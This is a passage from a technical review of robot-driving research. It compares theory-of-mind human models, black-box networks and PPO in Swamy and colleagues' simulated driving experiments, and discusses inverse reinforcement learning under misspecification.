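The theory so far concerns learning from someone's behaviour, but the clearest theory on the disadvantages of having no model at all comes from a problem without people, the *linear quadratic regulator*. In this problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus random noise, and the cost function is quadratic. Engineers can solve it exactly when they know the system, so it is useful for measuring how much performance is lost when the solution has to be learned. It also inspired the driving comparison by Swamy and colleagues, who reasoned that a method that struggles on a simple system with a known answer is unlikely to do well on a road.

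*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares two learners. The model-based learner tries random inputs, estimates the system by least squares, and computes the best controller for that estimate. The model-free learner uses *policy gradient*, which adjusts the controller directly in the direction that seems to lower the cost. The state has $s$ components, the input has $d$, and each learner gets $N$ trials of $T$ steps. The table below shows how the excess cost scales for large $N$ on a restricted family of systems. Its last column leaves out constant factors and uses 8 state components (two cars with four variables each), 2 input components and 5 steps.

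| Method | Excess cost scales as | Relative to model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | at most $sd/N$ | 1 |
| Policy gradient, no effective baseline | at least $T^2ds^3/N$ | 1,600 |
| Policy gradient, exact value function | at least $Tds^2/N$ | 40 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantage function | at least $d^2s/N$ | 2 |

A *baseline* is an estimate of how well things would have gone anyway, which the learner subtracts to reduce the noise in its gradient. The best two baselines in the table are unrealistically good, because calculating them exactly requires knowing the system. PPO has to estimate its advantages from data, so it doesn't automatically gain the factor of 2. Tu and Recht also prove that no method can beat the $sd/N$ scaling on this family.

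One way to understand the gap is that the model-based learner can use all $s$ components of the next state at each step, while policy gradient has to infer the effect of its controls from noisy total costs.

The setting favours models, however, because the true system and the model are both linear, so the model is not misspecified. Tu and Recht note the rule of thumb that model-free methods need more data but often perform better in the end, because they don't inherit a model's biases. Their theorem doesn't contradict this. It also doesn't help in choosing between a theory-of-mind model and a black-box one, since planners that use either are model-based.

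### What behaviour can reveal about rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning has limits that no amount of data removes. The driver in the merging example could be maximising the reward above. They could equally have the opposite reward and always choose the worst action under it, or have no preferences and a fixed habit of driving at $(30+20m)/(1+m)$. All three drivers behave identically at every $m$. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) proves that, in general, behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how they fall short of getting it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because the degenerate ones are about as simple as the intended one. Inferring preferences therefore requires something from outside the data, such as an assumption that people are roughly rational.

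The rival explanations make the same predictions only until circumstances change, so the ambiguity matters even to a robot that only needs forecasts. Suppose one driver has $\theta=1$ and notices everything, while another has $\theta=2$ but registers only half of any intrusion. Only the product of the weight and the attention enters the formula, so both drivers slow to 25 for a complete merge and are indistinguishable in any recording made so far. Then the robot starts using a bright indicator that everybody notices. The first driver still slows to 25, but the second now slows to 23.3. A robot that applies the reward it learned earlier can predict this difference only if it guessed each driver's attention correctly.

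A small error in the assumed behaviour can also cause a large error in the estimated reward. Suppose a driver has $\theta=1$ but habitually goes 0.5 slower than their optimum, and the robot's model doesn't include the habit. If the robot observes a complete merge, it estimates $\theta=1.2$, which is tolerable. If it observes an intrusion of $m=0.01$, it attributes the whole 0.5 to the intrusion, estimates $\theta=6.4$, and predicts 21.4 for a complete merge. As the intrusion shrinks towards zero, the error in $\theta$ grows without limit, even though the error in the human model stays at 0.5.

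In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan found that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under conditions they consider reasonable, however, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. The example illustrates both results, because the reward error stays in proportion only when the data include substantial intrusions.

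In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate identified which wrong assumptions the standard models can tolerate. A wrong $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model does little damage because it only rescales the reward. A wrong discount rate, or a wrong model of how actions change the world, can lead to the wrong reward under all the standard models. In their 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they concluded that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Driver models make this kind of assumption. For example, the theory-of-mind planner of Swamy and colleagues assumes that drivers look five steps ahead, although nobody knows how far ahead a given driver is looking.

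## Simulated driving when the human model's assumptions are right

In a simulation, the experimenters know how far ahead a driver looks because they programmed the driver. Swamy and colleagues used this to run what they believed was the first comparison of all three approaches on one task. Testing on real roads would have meant letting half-trained robots fail around people, and the results would have applied only to the human models available at the time. With a *human simulator*, a program that stands in for the person, they could choose how wrong the robot's assumptions were, and in their first experiment those assumptions were exactly right.

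The work exists in two versions, which partly contradict each other. Choudhury, Swamy, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan presented the first at the HRI conference in March 2019. Schulz joined them for a 2020 revision, which uses a different driving task and training procedure. Both versions use the same simulated driver, five-step horizon and network of three 128-unit layers.

### A driver that fits the model exactly

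Each car has a position, a speed and a heading, and its controls are acceleration and rate of turn. The simulated driver receives the robot's plan, finds the five-step plan of its own with the lowest total cost, carries out the first step and plans again. Its cost at each step is

$$\theta_1\,\mathcal{N}(p_R;\,p_H,\sigma_{\text{car}}^2) + \theta_2\big[\mathcal{N}(L_1;\,\ell,\sigma_{\text{lane}}^2)+\mathcal{N}(L_2;\,\ell,\sigma_{\text{lane}}^2)\big] - \theta_3\,\Delta y + \theta_4\big[e^{a-a_{\max}}+e^{\omega-\omega_{\max}}\big] + \theta_5\,c_{\text{off}}.$$

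Here $p_R$ and $p_H$ are the positions of the two cars, $\ell$ is the driver's sideways position, $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lane edges, and $\mathcal{N}(z;\mu,\sigma^2)$ is the height at $z$ of a bell curve centred on $\mu$. The five terms are the features listed earlier, and $\Delta y$ is forward progress. The fourth term rises steeply once the acceleration $a$ or turning rate $\omega$ passes its limit, and $c_{\text{off}}$ rises steeply once the car leaves the road. The experimenters tuned the weights by hand until the driving looked natural.

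The theory-of-mind learner gets everything in this formula except the five weights, and it gets the driver's planning method too. A short calculation shows how much that helps. At the driver's best plan, no small change to any control lowers the cost, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \Phi_i}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H} = 0,$$

where $\Phi_i$ is the $i$-th feature, with its sign, added up over the plan. Five steps with two controls each give ten equations in the five weights. Only the ratios between the weights affect what the driver does, which leaves four unknowns, so in principle one plan that brought every feature into play would be enough to find them. Real estimation needs more than that, because the recordings contain executed actions instead of plans, and a driver who replans at every step doesn't follow any one plan to the end. The black-box network, by comparison, has over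 33,000 parameters in the connections between its hidden layers alone, and nothing in its design implies that the driver is minimising anything.

Swamy and colleagues therefore expected theory of mind to win. The size of the win is more informative than the win itself, but it's best treated as a rough upper limit, since no real driver will match an engineer's formula this well. The ways the other methods failed are even more informative, and they differ between the editions.

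| | 2019 edition | 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting position | behind the driver, same lane | ahead of the driver, middle of three lanes |
| Best behaviour | make the driver move aside | merge left in front of the driver |
| Pre-training of both human models | none | driver alone on the road |
| Off-policy data | driver near a car on various trajectories | driver near a robot at constant velocity |
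| Trainings per data size, human models | 30 | 5 |
| Trainings of PPO | 1 | 4 |

### 2019: making the driver ahead move over

The robot in the 2019 task has much the same reward as the driver, except that forward progress counts ten times as much. Braking behind the driver wastes time, and a full lane change takes the robot further from its lane centre than necessary. The robot earns the most reward by pressing forward and getting the driver to make room, while staying close to its lane centre. Swamy and colleagues chose this manoeuvre because it seemed to require a robot that anticipates its own influence on the driver, but they don't recommend it on a road.

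They trained two versions of the black-box model. The off-policy network learned from the same recordings as the theory-of-mind model, and the on-policy network learned from the driver's responses to a robot using that network. They scored each trained model on 25 test environments, with starting states drawn from the same distribution as in training.

The robot using theory of mind earned the highest reward and needed the least data. It drove almost straight ahead and forced the driver out of the centre lane. The robot using the off-policy network never learned to get past the driver. The robot using the on-policy network did, but it changed lanes to do so and displaced the driver less. Its final reward was slightly lower than with theory of mind, and it used roughly 100 times as much data.

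The size of the gap is hard to judge from the reward alone. The 2019 chart showing both models' performance with this driver has an axis from 20,500 to 21,000, so the totals differ by no more than two or three per cent. But a fast car presumably gets most of that reward just for driving forward, whether or not it handles the other driver well. The percentage therefore understates the difference in behaviour.

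The hundredfold data gap also needs careful interpretation. In the same edition's tests with altered drivers, theory of mind levelled off at around 250 samples, which Swamy and colleagues describe as typical across their simulators. A network needing a hundred times as much data would level off at around 25,000 samples, but with one altered driver, who planned only one step ahead, the network levelled off at around 1,000. The ratio evidently depends on the driver and on the reward level at which the curves are compared, so "a lot more data" is a safer description than "a hundred times as much".

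In the 2019 abstract, Swamy and colleagues conclude that black-box approaches eventually dominate when there is enough interaction data. This conclusion refers to drivers who break the theory-of-mind model's assumptions. When the driver met those assumptions, the network never overtook theory of mind, which they explain by noting that on-policy training can converge on an inaccurate model. The network becomes accurate about the encounters its own robot brings about, but may stay inaccurate about the best possible encounters and the slightly different plans that the optimiser compares while searching.

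### 2020: merging in front of the driver

In the 2020 task, two trucks block the centre and right lanes ahead of the robot, so it has to move left. The driver starts behind the robot in the centre or left lane. If the robot merges in front, the driver slows down and the robot makes good progress. The robot can also wait for the driver to pass and merge behind, which is safe but slow. The test environments came from a more difficult subset of the training environments.

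Both human models were first trained on recordings of the driver alone, to teach them basics such as staying in lane and getting up to speed without revealing how a driver reacts to another car. The two models then made very similar predictions, but the robots using them behaved quite differently. With the theory-of-mind model, the robot could merge in front of the driver without any interaction data, and its reward rose further with off-policy data. The robot using the network planned to let the driver pass.

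More data didn't change the network's plan, and neither the off-policy nor the on-policy network improved noticeably on its initial reward. The on-policy result is a clear reversal of the 2019 result.

Only a third version of the network, which they call idealised, escaped this problem. They added training data from the optimal policy, a robot that planned with the true human simulator. According to the revision's text, this network matched the performance of theory of mind with about ten times as much data. But according to the caption to the learning curves, the robot with this network still waited, on average, for the driver to pass. The trajectories beside the curves are labelled 2,000, apparently a number of samples, so the caption may describe a stage before the network had caught up. The ranking was the same when they repeated the experiment without limits on the cars' controls.

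Theory of mind started close to its final performance, so "ten times the data" can only describe the last stretch of improvement. A ratio can't describe the gap in the data needed simply to merge in front, because theory of mind needed no interaction data for that.

### Why the networks kept waiting

As in the earlier toy case, the immediate cause is that the network was trained on a driver with nobody to react to, so it predicted no influence. This does not explain why two further kinds of data failed to correct the prediction.

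The off-policy recordings did show a driver reacting to another car, but the reactions were mild. In the cost formula, closeness to the robot enters as a bell curve of width $\sigma$. The slope of that curve pushes the driver to brake or swerve, and at distance $d$ it is proportional to $d\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$. Relative to its strength at one width ($d=\sigma$), the push falls to 45 per cent at two widths, about 5 per cent at three and 0.2 per cent at four. Recordings of a robot that holds a constant velocity a few widths away will therefore show a driver who barely responds.

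A theory-of-mind model can extrapolate from even a faint response. It estimates the weight $\theta_1$ from the small push at three widths, and the formula then implies a push eighteen times stronger at one width. The network gets the same faint response as data but has no built-in formula that implies the eighteenfold increase. The extrapolation works here because the simulated driver follows the formula by construction.

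On-policy data failed for the same reason that the flat curve in the earlier merging example went uncorrected. The robot let the driver pass, so each new round of data agreed with what the network already predicted. The network was wrong about what would happen if the robot merged, but the robot never did. Someone monitoring only the prediction error would have missed the problem, because the network was correct about almost everything that happened.

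Swamy and colleagues don't directly address why on-policy training worked in 2019 and got stuck in 2020, but the tasks suggest an answer. The 2019 robot started behind the driver and valued progress ten times as highly, so it would drive forward whatever its model predicted. Planners without any data in that version could work out how to make progress but not how to avoid the other car. They would have driven badly at first but collected useful data, because a driver has to react to a car bearing down on them. The 2020 robot had a tolerable way to avoid the driver altogether. If this is right, on-policy learning gets stuck when a robot with a poor model can still get by without influencing anyone, which describes a cautious robot car fairly well.

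The idealised data breaks the loop because it contains successful merges, and Ross and Bagnell had shown in theory why a learner needs data from situations that a good policy visits. Collecting such data this way is circular in practice, since anyone who already had the optimal policy for real drivers wouldn't need to learn a model of them. Ross and Bagnell list sources that are easier to obtain, including expert demonstrations and a trajectory that the designer would like the system to follow. The 2020 revision proposes either better exploration, which would require more data and mean worse driving in the meantime, or adding relevant recordings of people interacting with each other. A simulator can't show whether drivers respond to a robot as they do to a person.

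### Was the head start earned?

The most serious objection to the 2020 result concerns the pre-training. As in the toy case, the solo recordings contain no information about how much the driver minds a collision, so the theory-of-mind model's non-zero collision weight after pre-training must have come from its starting value. Pre-training kept the network from learning about influence, as intended, but the theory-of-mind model already had influence in its feature list.

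The revised paper concedes most of this. It says that if the theory-of-mind model had been initialised differently and the off-policy data had contained no influence, its robot would have looked the same as the robots with the off- and on-policy networks. On-policy training might not have helped either. The paper also cautions that its environment let the theory-of-mind model start at a very high level from pre-training alone, and that it's unclear how easily the model could do so elsewhere.

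This weakens the zero-sample result more than the rest, because that result shows how much a correct guess helps. The further improvement from off-policy data shows something about learning, since the theory-of-mind model learned a usable weight from mild reactions while the network, given the same recordings, did not. "Drivers try to avoid collisions" is also about as safe a guess as an engineer can make, and a theory-of-mind model at least provides an obvious place to put it, as a positive starting weight on one feature.

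A designer could also give a network such a guess, with more effort, by writing down a rough reward, simulating thousands of drivers who follow it, and pre-training the network on their reactions to cars cutting in. Neither edition includes this test, which would help show whether the network failed because it lacked the assumption that drivers have goals or because it had never seen anyone brake for another car.

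The revision also makes a claim that weakens the 2019 evidence. It says that in some environments, random predictions of the human are just as useful as accurate ones, for example when a robot starts behind a person and accelerates to move them out of the way. A black-box planner would do very well from the start in such an environment. The 2019 task closely resembles this example, yet the off-policy network did poorly in it, and the revision doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the claim is correct, the 2019 task measured the ability to predict influence less cleanly than its design suggested, and the merging task is the better test even though it had five trainings per data size.

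### The model-free baseline

PPO did worst in both editions. It used several orders of magnitude more data than the black-box planners and still earned less reward. In the 2019 edition, each PPO update used 8,192 frames. If one frame counts as one sample, the first update alone used over thirty times as much data as theory of mind typically needed to converge.

Part of this gap is a real disadvantage of learning without a model, and Swamy and colleagues note that it agrees with Tu and Recht's results on the linear quadratic regulator. They attribute the gap mainly to PPO having to learn the physics. In 2019 they tried to remove this disadvantage by pre-training the policy with the robot alone on the road, without counting those samples, and then introducing the driver. The policy then did no better than it had before pre-training. Gradually reducing the share of solo episodes from all to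 none gave similar learning curves. This suggests that having to learn to steer was not the whole problem.

The simulator was also awkward for PPO because the simulated driver reacts to the robot's plan, and a PPO policy doesn't make plans. In the 2019 edition, the driver instead optimised against the policy itself, so the driver's behaviour changed whenever the policy did. In the 2020 edition, the driver received a robot plan based on the assumption that the driver would hold a constant velocity. In a follow-up to the 2019 experiment, removing the driver's access to the robot's future plan left PPO's performance about the same.

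The remaining possible explanation is the algorithm and its settings. Swamy and colleagues acknowledged that more sample-efficient methods existed, and in 2020 they ran PPO with default parameters. They suspected that exploration was part of the problem, since PPO explores by adding Gaussian noise to the controls and a tight merge requires precise control. The single training run in 2019 and the four in 2020 also give little evidence of what a well-tuned policy could achieve.

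Work from the same period shows that PPO can learn to merge under more favourable conditions. In *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019) trained a PPO policy to change lanes before a dead end, in simulated traffic with initial gaps of 0.5 to 3 metres. The policy learned to probe the target lane repeatedly until it found room, and it outperformed two planners based on model predictive control. One treated other vehicles as stationary or moving at constant velocity, and the other used a neural network's forecasts. Neither planner inferred the drivers' goals, so the study didn't compare PPO with theory of mind.

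Several features of that study are relevant to the earlier failure. The policy chose how fast to change its acceleration and steering, which keeps the motion smooth even when the choices are noisy, and it drew those choices from a bounded distribution instead of a Gaussian. Waiting for the traffic to pass counted as failure, because there were always vehicles in the target lane until the 40-second limit. Probing was also worthwhile, because each simulated driver that noticed the robot's car at the edge of its lane had some chance of slowing down at every time step, and always slowed for a car directly in front. A policy that tries random actions will eventually encounter such a reaction.

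Giving the fine control to a separate controller also helps. In *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), PPO decides only when and how to change lanes, and a pre-defined controller carries out the manoeuvre. This system succeeded in 95 to 99 per cent of tests in dense simulated traffic. The figure isn't comparable with the rewards above, but it supports the suspicion that PPO failed at the merging task more because of the precise control required than because of the other drivers.

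*Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging* (Lubars, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared a reinforcement-learning agent with model predictive control on a simulated motorway entrance. The learned agent was more efficient and more comfortable for passengers, but it was less safe and coped worse with traffic patterns absent from its training.

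## Simulated driving when the human model's assumptions are wrong

Real drivers have blind spots, differ in how far ahead they look, and sometimes panic. The theory-of-mind model in these experiments accounts for none of this. To see how much that matters, Swamy and colleagues altered the simulated driver, mostly in one respect at a time, and repeated the comparison. They recorded new data from each altered driver and refitted the model's five weights, but kept its formula the same. They left PPO out of these tests because it had already performed so much worse.

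The 2019 edition has seven altered drivers, and the 2020 revision adds an aggressive one.

| Driver | What changes | Assumption it breaks | Ahead in 2019 with the most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Sees only cars inside a double cone with a 45-degree angle | The driver sees all around | Theory of mind |
| Lane prediction | Swerves out of its lane if the robot angles slightly towards that lane | The driver knows the robot's plan | Theory of mind |
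| Myopic | Plans one step ahead | The driver looks as far ahead as the robot | Network, after about 500 samples |
| Non-isotropic distance | Minds closeness differently lengthwise and sideways | Only the distance between the cars matters | Network, after about 900 samples |
| Bounded controls | Has half the comfortable acceleration and turning rate | The designer knows the driver's limits | Theory of mind |
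| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spots | The feature list is complete | Theory of mind |
| Panicking | Has bounded controls, and stops at once if a car is less than two car-lengths behind | The driver is optimising a reward | Network, by a wide margin |
| Aggressive | Does not slow down when the model predicts it will | The driver gives way to a merging car | (2020 only) |

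### Alterations that hardly mattered

Theory of mind kept its lead with four of the seven drivers in the 2019 task. Swamy and colleagues take this as a sign that the approach tolerates small mistakes. Their own explanation suggests that three of the four drivers (obstructed view, lane prediction and blind-spot protective) are weaker evidence of this. The robot starts directly behind the driver in the same lane, where it is almost always in the driver's field of view and almost never in a blind spot. The lane-prediction rule has no effect because the robot is already in the driver's lane. All three drivers therefore behaved much like the original one, and the robot rarely encountered what its model had left out.

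A different starting position would have made the test harder. If the 45 degrees are the full width of the cone, its edge lies 22.5 degrees from the direction the driver is facing. A car in the next lane, 3.7 metres to the side, is then visible only if it is at least about $3.7/\tan 22.5^\circ \approx 8.9$ metres ahead. If the robot starts to merge from closer than that, the driver can't see it, but its model predicts that the driver will brake.

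The driver with bounded controls did behave differently. It couldn't get out of the way quickly, so the robot spent longer close to it and earned less with either model. But theory of mind kept its lead, and the cost formula suggests why. Halving both limits changes the control cost to

$$\theta_4\big[e^{a-a_{\max}/2}+e^{\omega-\omega_{\max}/2}\big] = \theta_4\big[e^{a_{\max}/2}\,e^{a-a_{\max}}+e^{\omega_{\max}/2}\,e^{\omega-\omega_{\max}}\big].$$

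If the two limits have the same numerical value $m$, this is the original cost with $\theta_4$ multiplied by $e^{m/2}$. The model learns $\theta_4$ as one of its five weights, so inverse reinforcement learning can account for the whole change by raising $\theta_4$. If the limits differ, a single weight can't match both terms exactly, though it may come close. So if the alteration affects only this cost, the model can roughly represent a driver with weaker controls by learning different weights.

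### Where the network overtook

The other three drivers behave in ways that no setting of the weights reproduces, and with all three the network finished ahead.

For the non-isotropic driver, Swamy and colleagues stretched the bell-curve penalty around the other car so that it is longer than it is wide. If it is twice as long as it is wide, then at a distance of two sideways widths the penalty is 14 per cent of its peak for a car alongside and 61 per cent for a car behind, a ratio of about 4.5. The theory-of-mind model uses a circular bell curve, so its ratio is always 1, whatever the weight. The stated purpose of the stretching was to represent people who are more comfortable with a car behind them than beside them. A curve stretched along the road seems to do the reverse, but the theory-of-mind model is wrong either way. The theory-of-mind model did better at first, and the network passed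 it after about 900 samples.

The myopic driver is a more serious problem for the model because the model is wrong about how the driver plans, not just about what the driver wants. As a simplified example, suppose a driver moves over once the robot's projected distance at the end of the driver's look-ahead falls below 5 metres. If the robot gains 1 metre per step, a driver who looks five steps ahead reacts at 10 metres, and a driver who looks one step ahead reacts at 6. A five-step model can match the one-step driver at this closing speed by lowering its threshold to 1 metre. But the same threshold fails if the robot gains 2 metres per step, because the adjusted model then predicts a reaction at 11 metres, while the real driver waits until 7.

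In the simulation, untrained robots of both kinds drove forward and hit the myopic driver's car. By about 250 samples, where theory of mind typically levelled off, the robot using it had learned to change lanes and pass, while the robot using the network was still hitting the other car. The network robot's reward overtook the theory-of-mind robot's at about 500 samples and levelled off much higher, at about 1,000 samples. By 2,500 samples, the theory-of-mind robot was still changing lanes, but the network robot had learned to avoid a full lane change by forcing the driver out of the lane they shared.

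The earlier crossover for the myopic driver fits the bias-variance calculation, in which a flexible model needs less data to overtake a more biased one. However, the sample counts make the network look somewhat more data-efficient than it is. The theory-of-mind model learned from recordings of the driver near another vehicle, while the network in these tests learned on-policy, from encounters with its own half-trained robot. Some of its first few hundred samples came from a robot that was still crashing. On a real road, collecting 500 such samples would be far more dangerous than collecting 500 recordings.

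The panicking driver is the furthest from the model's assumptions. Stopping with a car close behind scores badly under the theory-of-mind reward because it gives up forward progress and brings the other car closer. The model therefore predicts that a driver pressed from behind will move away, but this driver stops. Even with the most data, the theory-of-mind robot narrowly skirted the stationary car, while the robot with the network changed lanes and passed it at full speed. Both robots earned less reward than with the original driver, because going around a stationary car means either changing lanes or driving close to it.

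The network finished ahead of the theory-of-mind model with three of the eight drivers (the original and seven altered versions). The 2019 abstract's claim that black-box approaches "eventually dominate" given enough interaction data is therefore too broad, though it does describe the three drivers whose behaviour the theory-of-mind model could not represent. The results are also weaker evidence about robustness to wrong assumptions than they seem, because four of the seven alterations were either irrelevant to the task or close to something the theory-of-mind model could fit by adjusting its weights.

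Swamy and colleagues describe the pattern as a tipping point, with theory of mind keeping its lead on one side, however much data the network has, and falling far behind on the other. But they did not measure the model's error separately from the robots' performance, so an engineer can't use the tipping point to predict which side a new driver will fall on. It would be more useful to compare the best-fitting model's predictions with what the driver does in the situations that good plans lead to. A model that ignores blind spots would pass this test in the 2019 task but might fail it in a merge.

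### A false prediction that earned more reward

In the 2020 merging task, the network often caught up with theory of mind when the driver was altered, but did not outperform it. Swamy and colleagues warn against reading this as stronger evidence for theory of mind than the 2019 edition provides. They attribute the result partly to wrong predictions that happened to work well with a short planning horizon, not to theory of mind predicting people better than the network.

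In the clearest case, the theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down for the merging robot. Yet the robot earned more reward with this false prediction than it would have with a true one.

This happens because the planner looks only five steps ahead, while much of the benefit of getting in front of the driver comes later. An example with invented numbers shows how this flaw and the human model's error can cancel out. Suppose that merging in front gains 0.5 units of reward per step compared with waiting, and that the drive lasts 20 steps. Merging in front of a driver who doesn't slow down loses 4 units in the first few steps, because the cars are so close. If the driver did slow down, the loss would be only 1 unit.

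| Prediction | Gain over 5 steps | Predicted cost | Robot's decision | Actual net result over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver holds speed (true) | 2.5 | 4 | Wait | 0 |
| Driver slows down (false) | 2.5 | 1 | Merge | 10 − 4 = +6 |

The robot with the true prediction waits, because within five steps the merge looks like a loss of 1.5. The robot with the false prediction expects a gain of 1.5, merges, pays more than it expected and still comes out 6 ahead. A planner with the true prediction and a horizon of more than 8 steps would also have merged. (The example leaves out replanning, which would let the robot abandon the merge when it saw that the driver wasn't slowing.)

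The false prediction helps only when the real cost falls within a certain range. Write $g$ for the gain per step, $h$ for the planning horizon, $N$ for the length of the drive and $c$ for the real cost of the merge. If the predicted cost is below $gh$, the robot will merge, and the error improves the result when

$$gh < c < gN.$$

With the numbers above, that means a real cost between 2.5 and 10. Below 2.5, the robot would have merged with either prediction. Above 10, the false prediction causes the robot to merge when it should wait. At $c=12$, for example, the robot loses 2 units by merging, while a robot with an accurate model would have waited.

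A serious collision would put $c$ far above any such range, and a forced merge is most likely to end in a collision when the other driver doesn't slow down. The extra reward in the simulation is therefore a poor reason to prefer the false model. A designer who wants the robot to merge more often can keep the accurate prediction and either lengthen the planning horizon or add an estimate of the reward beyond it.

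*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) found that extending the robot's planning horizon made little difference to people's outcomes when the robot's model ignored their own planning. When the robot did account for people's planning, a longer horizon helped keep them closer to their best path, although an unnecessarily long one added complexity and uncertainty.

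The aggressive driver also qualifies an assumption that is easy to make, that a perfect prediction gives the best possible plan. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, designed a robot that uses a cheap human model most of the time and switches to an expensive one when the extra reward justifies the extra computing. It switches from model $M_1$ to model $M_2$ when

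$$\hat r_R(M_2) - r_R(M_1) > \lambda\,\big[T(M_2) - T(M_1)\big],$$

where $r_R(M_1)$ is the robot's reward with the current model, $\hat r_R(M_2)$ is its estimated reward with the alternative, $T$ is the planning time each model needs, and $\lambda$ is the price of that time. To avoid running the most expensive model just to find out whether it is worth running, the robot substitutes the person's actual action for that model's prediction. Sripathy and colleagues treat the resulting reward as an upper limit on what the expensive model could achieve. This is sensible for the immediate reward, which is all their rule considers. It need not hold for the reward over a whole drive, since a robot that plans only a few steps ahead can do better with a false prediction, as it did with the aggressive driver.

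### Meeting a driver the model has not learned from

In all the tests so far, each model could learn from the altered driver. Swamy and colleagues also ran transfer tests, in which they trained models only on the original driver and then tested them on the altered ones. This is closer to what happens when a robot is first deployed in a new city.

In the 2019 edition, planning with theory of mind earned more reward than planning with the network for every altered driver, including the myopic and panicking ones. Both models transferred better when the alteration was small, and both did worse than models trained on the driver used in the test. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the network, which has more capacity, fit the original driver more closely and so transferred less well to altered ones.

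Part of the gap may have another source, since theory of mind already earned slightly more than the network with the original driver, and three of the altered drivers behave almost identically to the original in that task. For those three, the transfer test nearly repeats the first experiment. The myopic and panicking drivers are more informative because retraining reverses the ranking. Theory of mind did better when the network had no data from the new driver, but the network did much better once it had enough. The better choice for an unusual driver therefore depends on whether the robot can learn from that driver before good performance matters.

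The 2020 revision makes a softer claim, that theory of mind "tended to transfer better", even when the driver's behaviour had changed substantially. The qualification is appropriate, because a model that extrapolates from an assumption about people can transfer well to drivers who fit the assumption but still transfer badly to those who do the opposite. Such exceptions are easy to construct. For example, one driver in the earlier one-variable example slows for a mild intrusion but accelerates when the robot commits to the merge. Theory of mind gets this driver's final speed wrong by 7 metres per second, compared with 3.67 for the flat curve.

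When tested with the aggressive driver, a model that has learned only from the original driver will still predict that the driver slows down for a merging car. With a planner that looks five steps ahead, the robot can earn reward because of this error. A good transfer score in the merging task could therefore come from a helpful mistake, and the reward alone doesn't distinguish this from an accurate prediction.

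### Why the two editions disagree

By 2020, Swamy and colleagues had concluded that their original task was too easy, because most wrong predictions have the driver leaving the robot's lane, and that is enough to make the robot press forward. This can't hold for every driver, since the untrained robots ran into the myopic one. In the merging task, the robot must predict that the driver will make room if the robot moves over, and a random error is unlikely to produce that prediction.

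The change made things harder especially for the network. The 2019 robot provoked reactions even with a bad model, so the network's flexibility could help with the three drivers the theory-of-mind model couldn't represent. The 2020 robot waited instead, which is why the network needed the idealised data to compete. A flexible model benefits from making fewer wrong assumptions only if its data includes cases where the theory-of-mind model's assumptions fail.

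The new starting positions also changed which alterations mattered. With the robot ahead of the driver and moving across from another lane, the lane-prediction and obstructed-view drivers had more opportunity to behave differently from the original. The panicking driver had less, because under the 2019 definition it stops when another car comes close behind, and the robot merges in front. Otherwise it is just a driver with bounded controls, which the theory-of-mind weights can largely account for. The network's biggest advantage in 2019 thus depended on a rule that the best manoeuvre in 2020 would probably not trigger.

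Statistical noise may have contributed too. The revision used fewer training runs for each amount of data, so a small advantage for the network would have been harder to detect.

The revision keeps a weaker form of the original expectation, that a black-box model with the right data should do better on average when the assumptions about people are wrong, but its own experiments did not show this. The expectation is statistically reasonable, and the 2019 results with the myopic and panicking drivers support it. Together, the two editions suggest that "enough data" was the wrong condition in the 2019 abstract. The data also has to include the encounters that a good plan would produce, and the planner has to look far enough ahead for accurate predictions to improve its plan.

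### Which findings hold in both

In both editions, theory of mind was more useful than the network when there was little data, even for several drivers who broke its assumptions. The network did not match it in either edition when trained only on recordings of the original driver near another car. Theory of mind also generally transferred better in both, though the 2020 edition states this less firmly and shows that a good score can come from a false prediction.

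The crossover points at 500 and 900 samples come from the 2019 task alone and depend on its setup and on which alterations the experimenters chose. Neither number is a sensible estimate of how much data a network would need on a real road. The revision also doesn't establish that theory of mind stays ahead indefinitely, since its lead came partly from the planner's short horizon.

No one appears to have independently replicated either edition, and comparisons of this kind remain unusual. *AToM* (2025), which is about predicting people's movements over repeated encounters with a robot, notes that few methods have compared how different predictors affect the robot's planning. Swamy and colleagues also caution that their altered drivers may not represent how real people differ from the model. Each altered driver is still a short program that an engineer wrote, and most still optimise a reward,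 which gives theory of mind an advantage it may not have with real people.

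## Predicting recorded human drivers in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Recorded drivers are a harder test for both kinds of model because no engineer wrote the rules they follow. Recordings show only what each driver did, not what they would have done if another car had behaved differently. They are therefore good evidence of how well a model forecasts driving, but much weaker evidence of how well it predicts the effect of one car's actions on another driver.

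In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) compared an end-to-end network with a planner that used an inferred cost function, under conditions that differed from the training data. They believed this was the first such comparison. They used the INTERACTION dataset of real driving. In each example, a model takes 10 time steps of traffic as input and predicts one vehicle's path over the next 30.

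The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that processes a sequence one step at a time while keeping a summary of earlier steps. It summarises each nearby vehicle's history, pools the summaries, and outputs a bell curve over the target vehicle's position at each future step.

The planner is a theory-of-mind model whose weights are learned through inverse reinforcement learning. Its hand-written features cover speed relative to the limit, the gap to the car in front, acceleration and jerk, closeness to other vehicles, and distance to a short-term goal. The goal is the next stop sign if the driver would reach one within the horizon. Otherwise, it is the point they would reach in that time at the speed limit. Because the driver has to avoid other vehicles, the planner predicts those vehicles first, starting with the farthest from the driver and working inwards.

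Sun and colleagues created three kinds of unfamiliar condition:

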